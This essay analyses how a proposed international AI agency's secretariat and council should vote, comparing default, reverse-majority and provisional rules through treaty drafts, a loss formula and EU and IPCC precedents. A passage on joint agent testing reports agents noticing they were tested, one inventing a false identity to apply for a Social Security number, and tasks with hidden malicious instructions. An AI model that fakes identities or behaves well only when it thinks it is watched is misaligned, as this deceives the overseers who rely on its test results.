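# Which decisions of a proposed international AI agency could take effect by default

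## What a default decision is and what the proposed agencies would decide

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would test advanced AI systems, limit the computation developers may use to train them, and respond when such a system causes or nearly causes serious harm. No agency with these powers exists as of December 2026. Draft treaties for such an agency give it two main parts, modeled on the bodies that oversee the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A secretariat, a permanent technical staff under a director-general, would do the daily work and propose or make decisions. A council of member governments could approve or overturn what the secretariat does.

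A default decision is an act of the secretariat that takes effect, and stays in effect, unless the council overturns it. If governments cannot agree whether to back the act, it remains in force. A treaty can instead require a vote in favour, in which case the same disagreement blocks the act. The choice between these rules matters most for the United States and China, because most frontier AI development takes place there and an agency that did its job would sooner or later have to act against the wishes of one of them.

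### One training limit under four rules

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that forbids training runs using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. A compute threshold is an amount like this, above which a run must be monitored or is prohibited. A fixed threshold becomes less strict over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number needed falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level.

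Suppose the secretariat of a future agency lowers the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A company is ready to start a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is legal under the old ceiling but not the new one. The council has fifteen members with one vote each. Seven governments support the lower ceiling, seven oppose it, and one abstains.

Under a positive vote, the act has no effect until the council approves it. A majority of the fifteen members is eight, and the supporters have only seven, so the old ceiling stays and the company trains its model. The opponents can block the act without winning a vote of their own, as long as the supporters fall short of eight.

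Under a reverse majority, the new ceiling applies as soon as the secretariat adopts it, and a set majority of the council, say eight of the fifteen, can overturn it. In this case the opponents are one vote short, so the ceiling stays at 3 × 10²³ and the company has to shrink its run or give it up.

Negative consensus makes the act much harder to reject, because every member must agree to reject it. The seven opponents could not do so, and even fourteen could not if one government still wanted the lower ceiling.

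Provisional effect is a compromise in which the act applies at once but expires on a fixed date unless the council approves it. If the treaty sets that date at thirty days and the supporters again win only seven votes, the company waits a month, the old ceiling returns and the run begins. A lasting deadlock therefore has the same result as it would if the act had needed approval first, but a month later. The delay may still be useful, because it gives inspectors time to investigate a danger and sets a deadline for governments that would otherwise not act. The treaty also needs a rule on whether the secretariat may reissue the measure once it expires, since without one a determined director-general could make a temporary limit permanent.

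Reverse majority and negative consensus are both default rules. They differ only in the override threshold, which is the number or combination of council votes needed to overturn a default decision. In a council of *n* members with one vote each and an override threshold of *q* votes, a bloc of *k* members can annul a decision alone if *k* ≥ *q*. It can protect a decision alone, by preventing the other members from overturning it, if *n* − *k* < *q*. A single state can therefore annul alone only if *q* = 1, and protect alone only if *q* = *n*. With fifteen members and a threshold of eight, a bloc needs eight members to annul a decision and eight to protect one. If the threshold rises to ten, it needs ten members to annul and only six to protect.

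A council can also fail to decide without a split vote, if it lacks a quorum or the governments never put the item on the agenda. The table shows what happens to the lowered ceiling in that case, in an even split, and in a vote where almost everyone opposes it.

| Rule | Council never votes | 7 for, 7 against, 1 abstaining | 1 for, 14 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive vote, 8 to approve | Old ceiling | Old ceiling | Old ceiling |
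| Default decision, 1 vote to overturn | New ceiling | Old ceiling | Old ceiling |
| Reverse majority, 8 votes to overturn | New ceiling | New ceiling | Old ceiling |
| Negative consensus, 15 votes to overturn | New ceiling | New ceiling | New ceiling |
| Provisional effect, 8 to approve within 30 days | New ceiling for 30 days, then old | New ceiling for 30 days, then old | New ceiling for 30 days, then old |

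A default decision is weak if one vote can overturn it. It lets the secretariat act when governments are absent or slow to respond, but any government that objects can still overturn the decision.

The example concerns a stricter limit, but if the secretariat had raised the ceiling, the same default rules would have kept the looser limit in force during a deadlock. A default rule therefore favours caution only when the act that takes effect is cautious.

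### The five kinds of act

An agency would take many decisions that no government cares to dispute. Five kinds are likely to set governments against the secretariat.

An evaluation finding is a statement, based on tests, about what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the secretariat might find that a new model can, without human help, discover an unknown flaw in a power company's software and write working code to exploit it. Such a finding does not require anyone to act, but governments may still dispute it because customers, regulators and rival developers will read it.

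A compute-threshold update changes the number of operations at which monitoring or prohibition begins. For example, the secretariat lowered the ceiling to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. An update binds every member state at once, whereas an evaluation finding concerns a single model.

An incident classification rates how severe an event was. If an AI agent escapes its test environment and gets into another company's servers, the secretariat might rate the event as serious when the host government would have called it minor. Under a treaty that ties duties to ratings, the host might then have to notify every other member within hours.

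A compliance determination is a formal finding that a state has broken its obligations, and it is the only one of the five acts that accuses a government by name. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a state must keep every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre processors in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a breach need not be large. If inspectors found an undeclared cluster in a warehouse, the secretariat might determine that the state had violated the treaty.

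An emergency restriction stops or limits an activity before anyone has finished investigating it. For instance, the secretariat might halt a training run because an early version of the model shows signs of a dangerous ability.

One event can call for all five kinds of decision. Suppose tests show that a partly trained model is unexpectedly good at attacking computer networks. The secretariat issues a finding, halts the training run and rates the episode. It then discovers that the host state never reported the run, and concludes that the ceiling is too high for everyone. The rule for one decision therefore affects the others. If findings take effect by default but restrictions need a positive vote, the secretariat could issue an official warning about the model but be unable to stop its training when the council is deadlocked. Under the reverse rules, it could stop the run but be unable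 to publish its reasons.

### What exists in December 2026

The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), for two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel gives scientific advice, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion that held its first session in July 2026. The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) argues that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty on AI. An assessment by the panel might resemble an evaluation finding in content, but no state would have to act on it.

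The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai, has its own treaty, which 29 states signed on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that there were 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify, and he described the organisation as still in preparation, according to Yicai's *Foreign Ministry: China First to Ratify the Agreement* (2026).

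According to Magliveras, the organisation has a secretariat and a council, which makes the decisions. Two-thirds of all members make a quorum. Members must first exhaust every effort to reach consensus, after which two-thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision. A decision without consensus therefore needs a large majority of votes in favour. Magliveras calculates that any 13 of the 29 original signatories could pass a decision, but this appears to be a mistake, because the quorum would be 20 and two-thirds of 20 voting members is 14. With 38 members, the quorum rises to 26 and the minimum number of votes needed rises to 18, again if everyone present votes. He also warns that the organisation could start work with three members and pass decisions with one vote in favour. With two members present, however, both would have to vote in favour, unless one abstained and the rules didn't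 count abstentions.

The functions that Magliveras lists for the organisation are all civilian. They include matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, building skills in poorer countries, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. He thinks the organisation might one day produce legally binding principles, but none of the functions he lists would let its secretariat test a company's model, cap a training run or find a state in breach. He also expects the organisation's promoters to look for members in Asia, Africa and perhaps Latin America, and to care little whether Western states join. Without Western states, the organisation would leave out much of the frontier AI industry.

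The third arrangement does include both leading powers. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views" on risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI. By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two countries had launched it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

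The incident channel comes closest to incident classification, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The announcements describe talks between the two governments and mention no joint staff who could rate an incident for both. If Washington thought an incident serious and Beijing did not, there would be no joint rating to approve or overturn.

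### The voting rules in two treaty drafts

An AI agency with real powers exists only in proposals. Two drafts from 2025 set out full treaty articles, including voting rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in November and repeats many of the September articles almost word for word. Both would halt progress towards superintelligence, a much more drastic aim than supervising a growing industry. Neither is close to adoption. *A Tentative Draft* acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will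 for their agreement does not yet exist. The drafts are useful because writing them required choosing rules, and the rules in the two drafts are very different.

The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. The Conference of the Parties, in which every member state has one vote, meets at least once a year, sets overall policy and the budget, and considers compliance matters reported by the Executive Council. The Executive Council supervises the agency's work and has fifteen seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and states elected for two-year terms fill the other ten. The Technical Secretariat, led by a director-general, does the technical work.

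The permanent members have no veto on this council. Most decisions need a majority, but appointing or recalling the director-general takes two-thirds. Ten members make a quorum. The general clause does not specify whether a majority means a majority of all fifteen members or of those who vote. The clause on urgent technical changes is more detailed. It gives members 24 hours to reach consensus, after which a majority of those present and voting can decide. If only ten members attended, six could approve a change without the votes of the United States or China.

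Under the draft, the secretariat's proposals need a positive vote. The director-general proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards, and the council must approve them. The main exception is a clause that lets urgent changes apply for thirty days. The draft also contains a default that favours whoever wants to train a model. A state must report any planned run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run is approved by default if the agency does not respond within thirty days. This protects against neglect, but it does little to stop the agency from deliberately withholding an answer, because the agency can extend the period as often as it likes.

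Scher and colleagues replaced the fifteen seats with two, initially held by the United States and China, though their Executive Council can admit other members. They argue that the countries that matter most to AI development should have the most power over the agreement, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties must consent to a change. A Coalition Technical Body with its own director-general sits below the council. Anything the council itself initiates requires consensus, so a proposal fails if the two governments disagree.

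Under the draft, by contrast, a decision of the technical body stands unless either government vetoes it in the council. The council may also delegate powers to the technical body, subject to the same veto. By the definitions above, these are default decisions with an override threshold of one vote, although Scher and colleagues do not use that term. The rule does not cover changes to technical definitions and safeguards, which begin as proposals, or urgent changes to a compute threshold, which expire after thirty days unless the council approves them.

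The September and November drafts differ widely on how to exempt uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles from the training ceiling. The September draft required the agency to get a two-thirds vote of the council, which means ten governments if all fifteen take part. The November draft lets the technical body grant an exemption itself, and the exemption holds unless the United States or China objects. Training runs below the ceiling but large enough to need a report are no longer approved by default. The September draft treated silence as consent for these runs, while the November draft requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

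Scher and colleagues defend their structure because it lets the technical body decide quickly, and they are right that a decision would not have to wait for a meeting or a quorum. But this advantage mostly disappears in a dispute between the United States and China. If the United States supports a decision and China opposes it, China can override it with one vote, just as it could block it if consensus were required. China would have to object openly, whereas under a positive vote it could block a decision by not acting, and that difference may matter diplomatically. The article on the council also sets no deadline for a veto, so a developer relying on an exemption could not know when it was no longer at risk of being overturned.

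In the November draft, either government can cancel the director-general's decisions. Removing the director-general presumably requires both governments, because the council would have to initiate it, so either one could also block a removal. Appointment requires both too, so a quarrel at the end of a four-year term could leave the post empty, and a technical body without a head would have trouble making any decisions. In the September draft, six of the fifteen members can block either an appointment or a dismissal.

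Changing the number of votes needed to annul the technical body's decisions would not fix the November design while the council has only two members. If one vote is enough, either government can annul a decision alone. If both votes are needed, either government can protect a decision alone, so the technical body could act against China with American support, or against the United States with Chinese support. The draft allows the council to add members, which would make an intermediate threshold possible, but under the present wording every new member would also receive a veto.

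## How to tell whether a decision suits a default rule

The September draft requires a positive vote, with its main exception being changes where waiting would pose a security risk. Urgency is a good reason to let an act apply before governments have voted on it, but it also matters whether outsiders can check the act, whether a later vote can undo a mistake, whether the act applies to every state alike, and whether it orders anyone to do anything.

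### What to check in an act

A vote by diplomats adds little when outsiders can check the secretariat's finding. If the secretariat reports that an AI model solved 70 of 100 published hacking tasks, anyone with access to the model can run the tasks again, so a wrong score will probably come to light however the council votes. A vote adds much more when the secretariat concludes that a government deliberately hid a cluster of chips, because that conclusion may rest on an informant whom the secretariat cannot name, and no outsider can repeat the work.

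The harm from delaying a decision depends on how soon it has to apply, which is separate from how important it is. Under *Article IV* of the September draft, the agency can order a pause in a training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. If the council took three weeks to approve the order, the run might finish first. The legal definition of an AI chip matters more than most pause orders, but debating it for a few months would usually do no harm.

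A developer can usually restart a paused run from a saved copy, so a mistaken pause wastes time and money. If the secretariat publishes a company's secret training methods, no later vote can make them secret again. Failing to act can also be irreversible. Once a developer has put a dangerous model online for anyone to download, governments cannot recall every copy, even if the council then approves a restriction it blocked the week before.

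A rule for counting training operations binds every member, so each government that votes on it must also follow it. But when the decision is whether to inspect one country's data centre, other governments can support the inspection to embarrass a rival or oppose it to protect an ally. The September draft requires a majority of the council to approve each challenge inspection, a search that one state requests on another's territory. A rule worded to cover every member can still single out one country in practice, as a ceiling of 3 × 10²³ FLOP does if only one country has a developer ready to train above that level.

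Finally, some acts bind, while others, such as evaluation findings, only inform. Whether an act binds depends on the treaty as a whole. For example, if the treaty bans any model that the secretariat finds able to write working cyberattacks, that finding has the effect of an order.

Many acts do well on some of these points and badly on others. A pause order is urgent and mostly reversible, but it is binding and applies to only one developer. Comparing such acts requires a way to weigh the points against each other.

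### Weighing the two mistakes

The agency can err by letting a right act fail or a wrong act stand. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review by the research organisation Forethought, describes a similar trade-off. Drawing on the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, it explains that requiring more votes makes it harder for a council to decide anything but means that fewer states are outvoted. The formula below is original, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

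Let *p* be the chance that the secretariat is right. The loss is *L* when a right act fails and *W* when a wrong act stands. Under a positive vote, a right act fails with probability *b* and a wrong act passes with probability *a*. Under a default rule, the council overturns a right act with probability *c*, and a wrong act survives with probability *s*. The expected losses are:

Positive vote: *pbL* + (1 − *p*)*aW*

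Default rule: *pcL* + (1 − *p*)*sW*

The default rule is better when its expected loss is smaller, that is, when (1 − *p*)(*s* − *a*)*W* < *p*(*b* − *c*)*L*. If wrong acts are more likely to survive under a default rule than to pass a positive vote (*s* > *a*), this becomes:

*W*/*L* < *p*(*b* − *c*) / ((1 − *p*)(*s* − *a*))

The numerator is the number of right acts a default rule saves, and the denominator is the number of extra wrong acts it leaves in force.

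Suppose half of all right acts fail a positive vote (*b* = 0.5), while the council overturns only 5% of them under a default rule (*c* = 0.05), and that 10% of wrong acts pass a positive vote (*a* = 0.1), while 60% survive under a default rule (*s* = 0.6). If the secretariat is right nine times out of ten, the limit is 0.9 × 0.45 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 8.1. The default rule is better unless a wrong act does more than about eight times as much damage as the loss of a right one. If the secretariat is right only eight times out of ten, the limit falls to 3.6. It also falls to 3.6 if the secretariat is right nine times out of ten but only a quarter of right acts fail a positive vote, so an agency whose council seldom deadlocks has much less need of default rules.

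Nobody has measured these probabilities for an AI agency, but other institutions provide some evidence about them. A right act can fail a positive vote even when few members oppose it. Until 2004, the European Union could impose lasting duties on goods that foreign companies sold too cheaply only if a simple majority of member states voted in favour, so abstentions counted as votes against a duty. *Council Regulation (EC) No 461/2004* (2004) gives this as the reason for switching to a reverse majority with a one-month deadline. The switch lowered *b* even though no government's opinion had changed.

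Default rules make acts harder to overturn, whether those acts are right or wrong. Galbraith (2013) argued in *Treaty Options* that the way a treaty frames a choice strongly affects what states do. In one comparison, reported by Hyvarinen in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, only a small percentage of states accepted the International Court of Justice's power to settle disputes under a treaty when they had to opt in, but 80% kept it when they had to opt out. The figures suggest that governments often leave a default alone, whatever its merits, but they cannot supply a value for *c* or *s* because those states were choosing their own obligations rather than voting in a council.

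A strict positive vote does not stop every wrong act either. The World Economic Forum (2015) described a model by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which jurors vote strategically. In this model, a jury that must be unanimous is more likely to convict an innocent person than one that decides by majority. A juror with doubts can express them only by blocking the verdict, and may go along with the others instead. The value of *a* is therefore above zero even under consensus.

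### Delay and irreversible harm

The basic formula counts a right act as a complete success even if it passes late. Let *d* be the share of *L* that accrues while the secretariat waits for approval. A right act that passes still loses *dL*, so *b* becomes *b* + (1 − *b*)*d*. Let *e* be the share of *W* that remains after the council overturns a wrong act. Then *s* becomes *s* + (1 − *s*)*e*. The table leaves the other numbers unchanged.

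| Type of act | Limit on *W*/*L* if *p* = 0.9 | Limit on *W*/*L* if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs nothing, an override undoes all harm | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Waiting loses 80% of the benefit | 15.3 | 6.8 |
| An override undoes none of the harm | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Both | 8.5 | 3.8 |

Urgency nearly doubles the limit and irreversible harm nearly halves it, so an urgent act that would do irreversible harm has roughly the same limit as an act with neither feature. An emergency is therefore a poor argument for a default rule if the act itself would do such harm.

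Provisional effect avoids some of this trade-off. Suppose the council always votes after thirty days, and the result does not depend on whether the act is already in effect. The choice of rule then matters only during those thirty days. If a share *f* of *L* and a share *g* of *W* fall within them, provisional effect is better than waiting when *W*/*L* < *pf* / ((1 − *p*)*g*). For example, suppose a danger would do half its damage in the first month, while a mistaken restriction would do only a tenth of its damage in that time. Provisional effect is then better if *W* is less than 45 times *L* when the secretariat is right nine times out of ten, and less than 5 times *L* when it is right only half the time. A secretariat that nobody would trust to stop something for a year could therefore still reasonably have the power to stop it for a month.

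### When governments disagree about the losses

The formula uses a single value for *L* and a single value for *W*, but governments can agree on every fact and still disagree about which mistake is worse. Such disagreements can last for decades, as they have over the EU's approvals of genetically modified food. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk, the European Commission drafts a decision, and committees of member states vote on it. A qualified majority (at least 55% of the states, with at least 65% of the population) can approve or reject the draft. If neither side has enough votes, the Commission can usually adopt the draft anyway.

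The European Commission reported in *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) that governments had never reached a qualified majority either way since the 2003 law came into force, and that most of their objections were not scientific. These deadlocks have continued. According to the Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the health and food-safety committees gave 1,066 positive opinions in 2024 and no negative ones. They deadlocked only ten times, each time over genetically modified products. All ten cases deadlocked again on appeal, and the Commission adopted every one.

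The Commission is a party to this dispute, and its opponents contest more than the science. In *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), a resolution of 8 July 2026, the European Parliament complained that the risk assessment for one maize included no long-term toxicity studies. It also objected to competition from imports and to a "persistent democratic deficit" when the Commission authorises crops without a qualified majority, and better tests would not resolve those two objections.

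Disagreement of this kind affects the calculation in two ways. First, if governments vote purely on their interests, a wrong act is as likely to pass the council as a right one, so *a* = 1 − *b* and *s* = 1 − *c*. The limit then reduces to *p* / (1 − *p*), which is 9 at *p* = 0.9 and 4 at *p* = 0.8, slightly higher than in the original example because the council no longer filters out mistakes. Second, a government that puts *W*/*L* at 12 will still prefer a positive vote even after learning that the average member puts it at 5. An agency that needs both the United States and China should therefore use the higher of their two ratios.

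The EU's remedy for crops was to let governments ban the growing of an approved plant on their own territory. That works only when the consequences stay mostly within each country. If one state could exempt itself from a limit on AI training, the others would still face the danger from its models. It would be better for an AI agency to have governments decide by positive vote how much risk to accept, which is a question of values, and write down criteria that the secretariat would apply by default. Governments would still disagree, but they would do so once, when they adopt the criteria, rather than every time the secretariat acts.

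### Whether the secretariat would overreach

If a secretariat's proposals take effect unless a majority votes against them (a "reverse majority" rule), it can propose more than a majority would vote for. Agence Europe (2004) reported that when the EU adopted this rule for import duties, Xavier Durieu, head of the retail trade association EuroCommerce, expected it to produce more duties and higher prices. His members sold imported goods, so they had an interest in the outcome. Seikel (2016) argued that a similar change to the EU's procedure for excessive government deficits looked technical but shifted the balance between the Commission and the member states.

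A more powerful secretariat will not necessarily make more mistakes, since some of its bolder proposals may be right acts that governments would have blocked. The danger is that a smaller share of its proposals will be right, which lowers *p*. Take a hundred proposals, ninety of them right, with the original probabilities and a wrong act three times as harmful as the loss of a right one. The total expected loss is 48*L* under a positive vote and 22.5*L* under a default rule. Each additional wrong proposal adds 1.8*L* to the default rule's total, so the default rule remains better until the secretariat adds a fifteenth. If a wrong act is six times as harmful, the totals are 51*L* and 40.5*L*, and the third additional wrong proposal makes a positive vote better. Overreach can thus cancel the benefit of a default rule well before *W*/*L* reaches the original limit of 8.1.

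The EU's experience is fairly reassuring. According to the European Commission's *Working of committees in 2023* (2024), committees gave 2,039 opinions that year, of which only 31 were deadlocks and one was negative, and the Commission withdrew the draft that received the negative one. It could usually have adopted an act after a deadlock, yet it seldom put forward anything that governments would not support. Some governments may have voted yes because they expected to lose, so the figures probably overstate how much they agreed. The Commission deals with the same governments hundreds of times a year, so it has reason to keep their goodwill. An AI agency would probably take fewer decisions, with more at stake in each, and a director-general near the end of a term might care less about the next vote.

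A treaty can reduce the danger by requiring published reasons and limiting how far a single default decision can go. Weakening the secretariat in general would have its own drawbacks. Forethought cites a survey in which staff of international organisations associated autonomous secretariats with better problem-solving and consensus rules with worse problem-solving. However, staff are not neutral judges of their own independence, and the survey recorded their perceptions rather than results.

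### Four grades

An act can be final without a council vote, meaning the council cannot overturn it. In the formula, *c* becomes 0 and *s* becomes 1. With the original numbers, removing the council's override reduces the expected loss only if *W*/*L* is below 1.1 at *p* = 0.9, or below 0.5 at *p* = 0.8. This grade therefore suits informational, non-binding acts that outsiders can repeat and the secretariat can correct.

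Default with override suits binding acts that apply to every state alike, follow written criteria and leave time to repair a mistake. The number of votes needed for an override affects both *c* and *s*, because a lower threshold removes more wrong acts but also more right ones.

Provisional effect suits acts that would come too late if they waited for a vote, provided that a mistaken act would do most of its harm only if it stayed in force past its expiry date. Such an act can be binding and can single out one state or company, because it lapses unless the council approves it.

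Everything else needs a positive vote, including acts that would do lasting damage if they were wrong, accusations that rest on evidence outsiders cannot check, and choices about how much risk to accept. Governments have generally made a similar distinction. Forethought found that international organisations usually keep their strictest voting rules for money, security and treaty amendments.

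## Whether test results on AI models should be open to a political veto

An evaluation finding usually combines a measured result, a judgement about what it means and a consequence for the developer. Suppose a new model solves 70 of the 100 hacking tasks the secretariat gives it, which is the measured result. From that score and other evidence, the secretariat judges that the model could break into a power company's network without human help. If the treaty forbids the release of models with that ability, the consequence is that the developer can't release it.

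A council vote on the test result would add little, since a government that doubts the score could ask for a repeat test. Judging whether the result shows an unacceptable danger is partly technical and partly a choice about how much danger to accept, and governments have a legitimate say in that choice. A prohibition based on that judgement needs the same political authority as any other binding act.

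### How far a score depends on the test

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The benchmark consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model needed a special test setup to reach 100%. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

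ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had found a similar gap in September with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted setup also preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted the standard score from 38.6% to 62.7%, while the adapted score stayed above 98% at both levels.

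Both scores are accurate, but the standard setup makes it easier to compare models from different companies, while the adapted one comes closer to the most a model can do. An agency looking for dangerous abilities should care more about the maximum, because an attacker would use whatever setup worked best. Without a rule, each side could quote the score it preferred. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the 99.9%, while Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited that score to the software around the model.

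The reaction to ARC-AGI-3, which does not test for danger, shows how people can accept a test result and still dispute the judgement based on it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called GPT-6 Astra's performance impressive, but his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) denied that it proved the model had general intelligence, because nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

### What national institutes found when they tested together

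Government AI safety institutes have run several joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, including Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Commission, but not the United States or China. The institutes were mainly interested in how to test agents and treated the models' scores as secondary.

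Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. On average, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. These figures are rough, because each model had a single run per language. For a score of 46% on 156 tasks, sampling error alone gives a margin of about eight percentage points either way.

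The marking was uncertain too. Two other models and a separate group of human annotators judged the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, the better AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the weaker one on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. The humans also disagreed with each other about some cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

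The United Kingdom led the part on hacking, in which two more unnamed models made ten attempts at each task. One solved 67.5% of the tasks in the Intercode benchmark but only 10.5% of those in the harder Cybench. On 39 of Intercode's 79 tasks, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Repeating the tests made the average more certain, but repeats beyond about the fifth attempt added little. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect, so a score does not depend on every detail of the setup.

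Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents had to download a file that opened in an ordinary browser but that the test machine could not reach, so both models failed all ten attempts. Such errors can lower a model's score and make it look safer than it is.

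Agents can also recognise that they are in a test. Seah and colleagues found at least seven such cases in English, two with one model and five with the other. In one, an agent invented a false identity, used it to apply for a Social Security number and then described the task as an exercise. Many of the cases arose because the test's tools were unrealistic, and the institutes did not count cases in other languages, so nobody can calculate a general rate from these seven. An agent that believes its victim is imaginary may do things it would otherwise refuse to do, and so look more dangerous than it is, while one that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested would look safer than it is.

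### What a finding should contain

Each finding should come with a published method covering the test setup, the number of attempts, and who or what marked the answers. The secretariat should keep some tasks secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. It can still describe the kind of task and publish retired examples.

Each score should also come with an error range. If a model solves 70 of 100 hacking tasks, the usual 95% range is about 61% to 79%. This range accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for a poor setup or a biased judge. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is much wider than this range, so the secretariat should test on more than one setup and report every score.

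The developer and every council member should have the right to request one repeat test. Different staff would run it on new tasks, and the secretariat would publish both results. If the dispute is about whether the model recognised that it was being tested, the repeat should use more realistic tasks, because an identical test would probably have the same flaw. National institutes could take part, as Korea's and Singapore's did in a joint exercise reported in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

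The repeat test makes it reasonable to do without a vote. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, if the secretariat were right 99 times out of 100 instead of 90, the limit on *W*/*L* for acts without an override would rise from 1.1 to about 12.

### How governments approve the climate panel's summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control over expert findings. Scientists write its reports, and government representatives approve and accept them in plenary (IPCC, 2024). Governments approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus.

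This usually takes a week, according to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*. The authors sit on a podium and respond to objections, and small groups leave the room to negotiate difficult sentences. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If no compromise is possible, governments can record their disagreement or agree to delete the sentence. They can hardly rewrite it without the authors' consent, since that would expose the panel to severe criticism. One paragraph on climate justice survived only because its authors threatened to resign. An AI agency's employees might find it harder to threaten to resign, because they would depend on the agency for their salaries.

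The most detailed study of the results is fairly favourable. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts of eight summaries with the final versions. Government review and approval lengthened the summaries by 17% to 53% and made some easier to read. In one summary, authors made 598 of the 886 revisions before the plenary began, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. However, Mach and colleagues themselves classified the purposes of the revisions, and one co-author, Christopher Field, had belonged to the IPCC's leadership.

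They also found large cuts to politically sensitive text. A section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income were removed. Passages on scientific findings grew, with the one on observed warming going from 132 words to 217 and the one on cumulative emissions from 145 to 275. *Changing climate change* records that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and that it was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved.

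Agreeing on the wording of a judgement can take as long as agreeing on a number. According to the climate scientist Michael Mann's account in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*, scientists and delegates from oil-exporting countries spent two days in 1995 debating whether to call human influence on the climate "appreciable" or "discernible", and chose "discernible". In 2023, a sentence calling fossil fuels the root cause of climate change was left out of a summary after Saudi Arabia objected, according to a journalist quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Delegates to an AI agency could also spend days debating whether to call a model's hacking ability "dangerous" or merely "notable".

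Governments can also influence a report before the plenary. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) found that scientists who wrote the panel's 2022 summary on cutting emissions were more likely to accept a government's comments if they worked in that country. This is a correlation, and a survey experiment that randomly varied the government's nationality found no effect. Even so, removing the council's vote would not by itself make a secretariat impartial. An AI agency should publish governments' comments and its replies, and avoid testing a model only with staff from the developer's country or its main rival.

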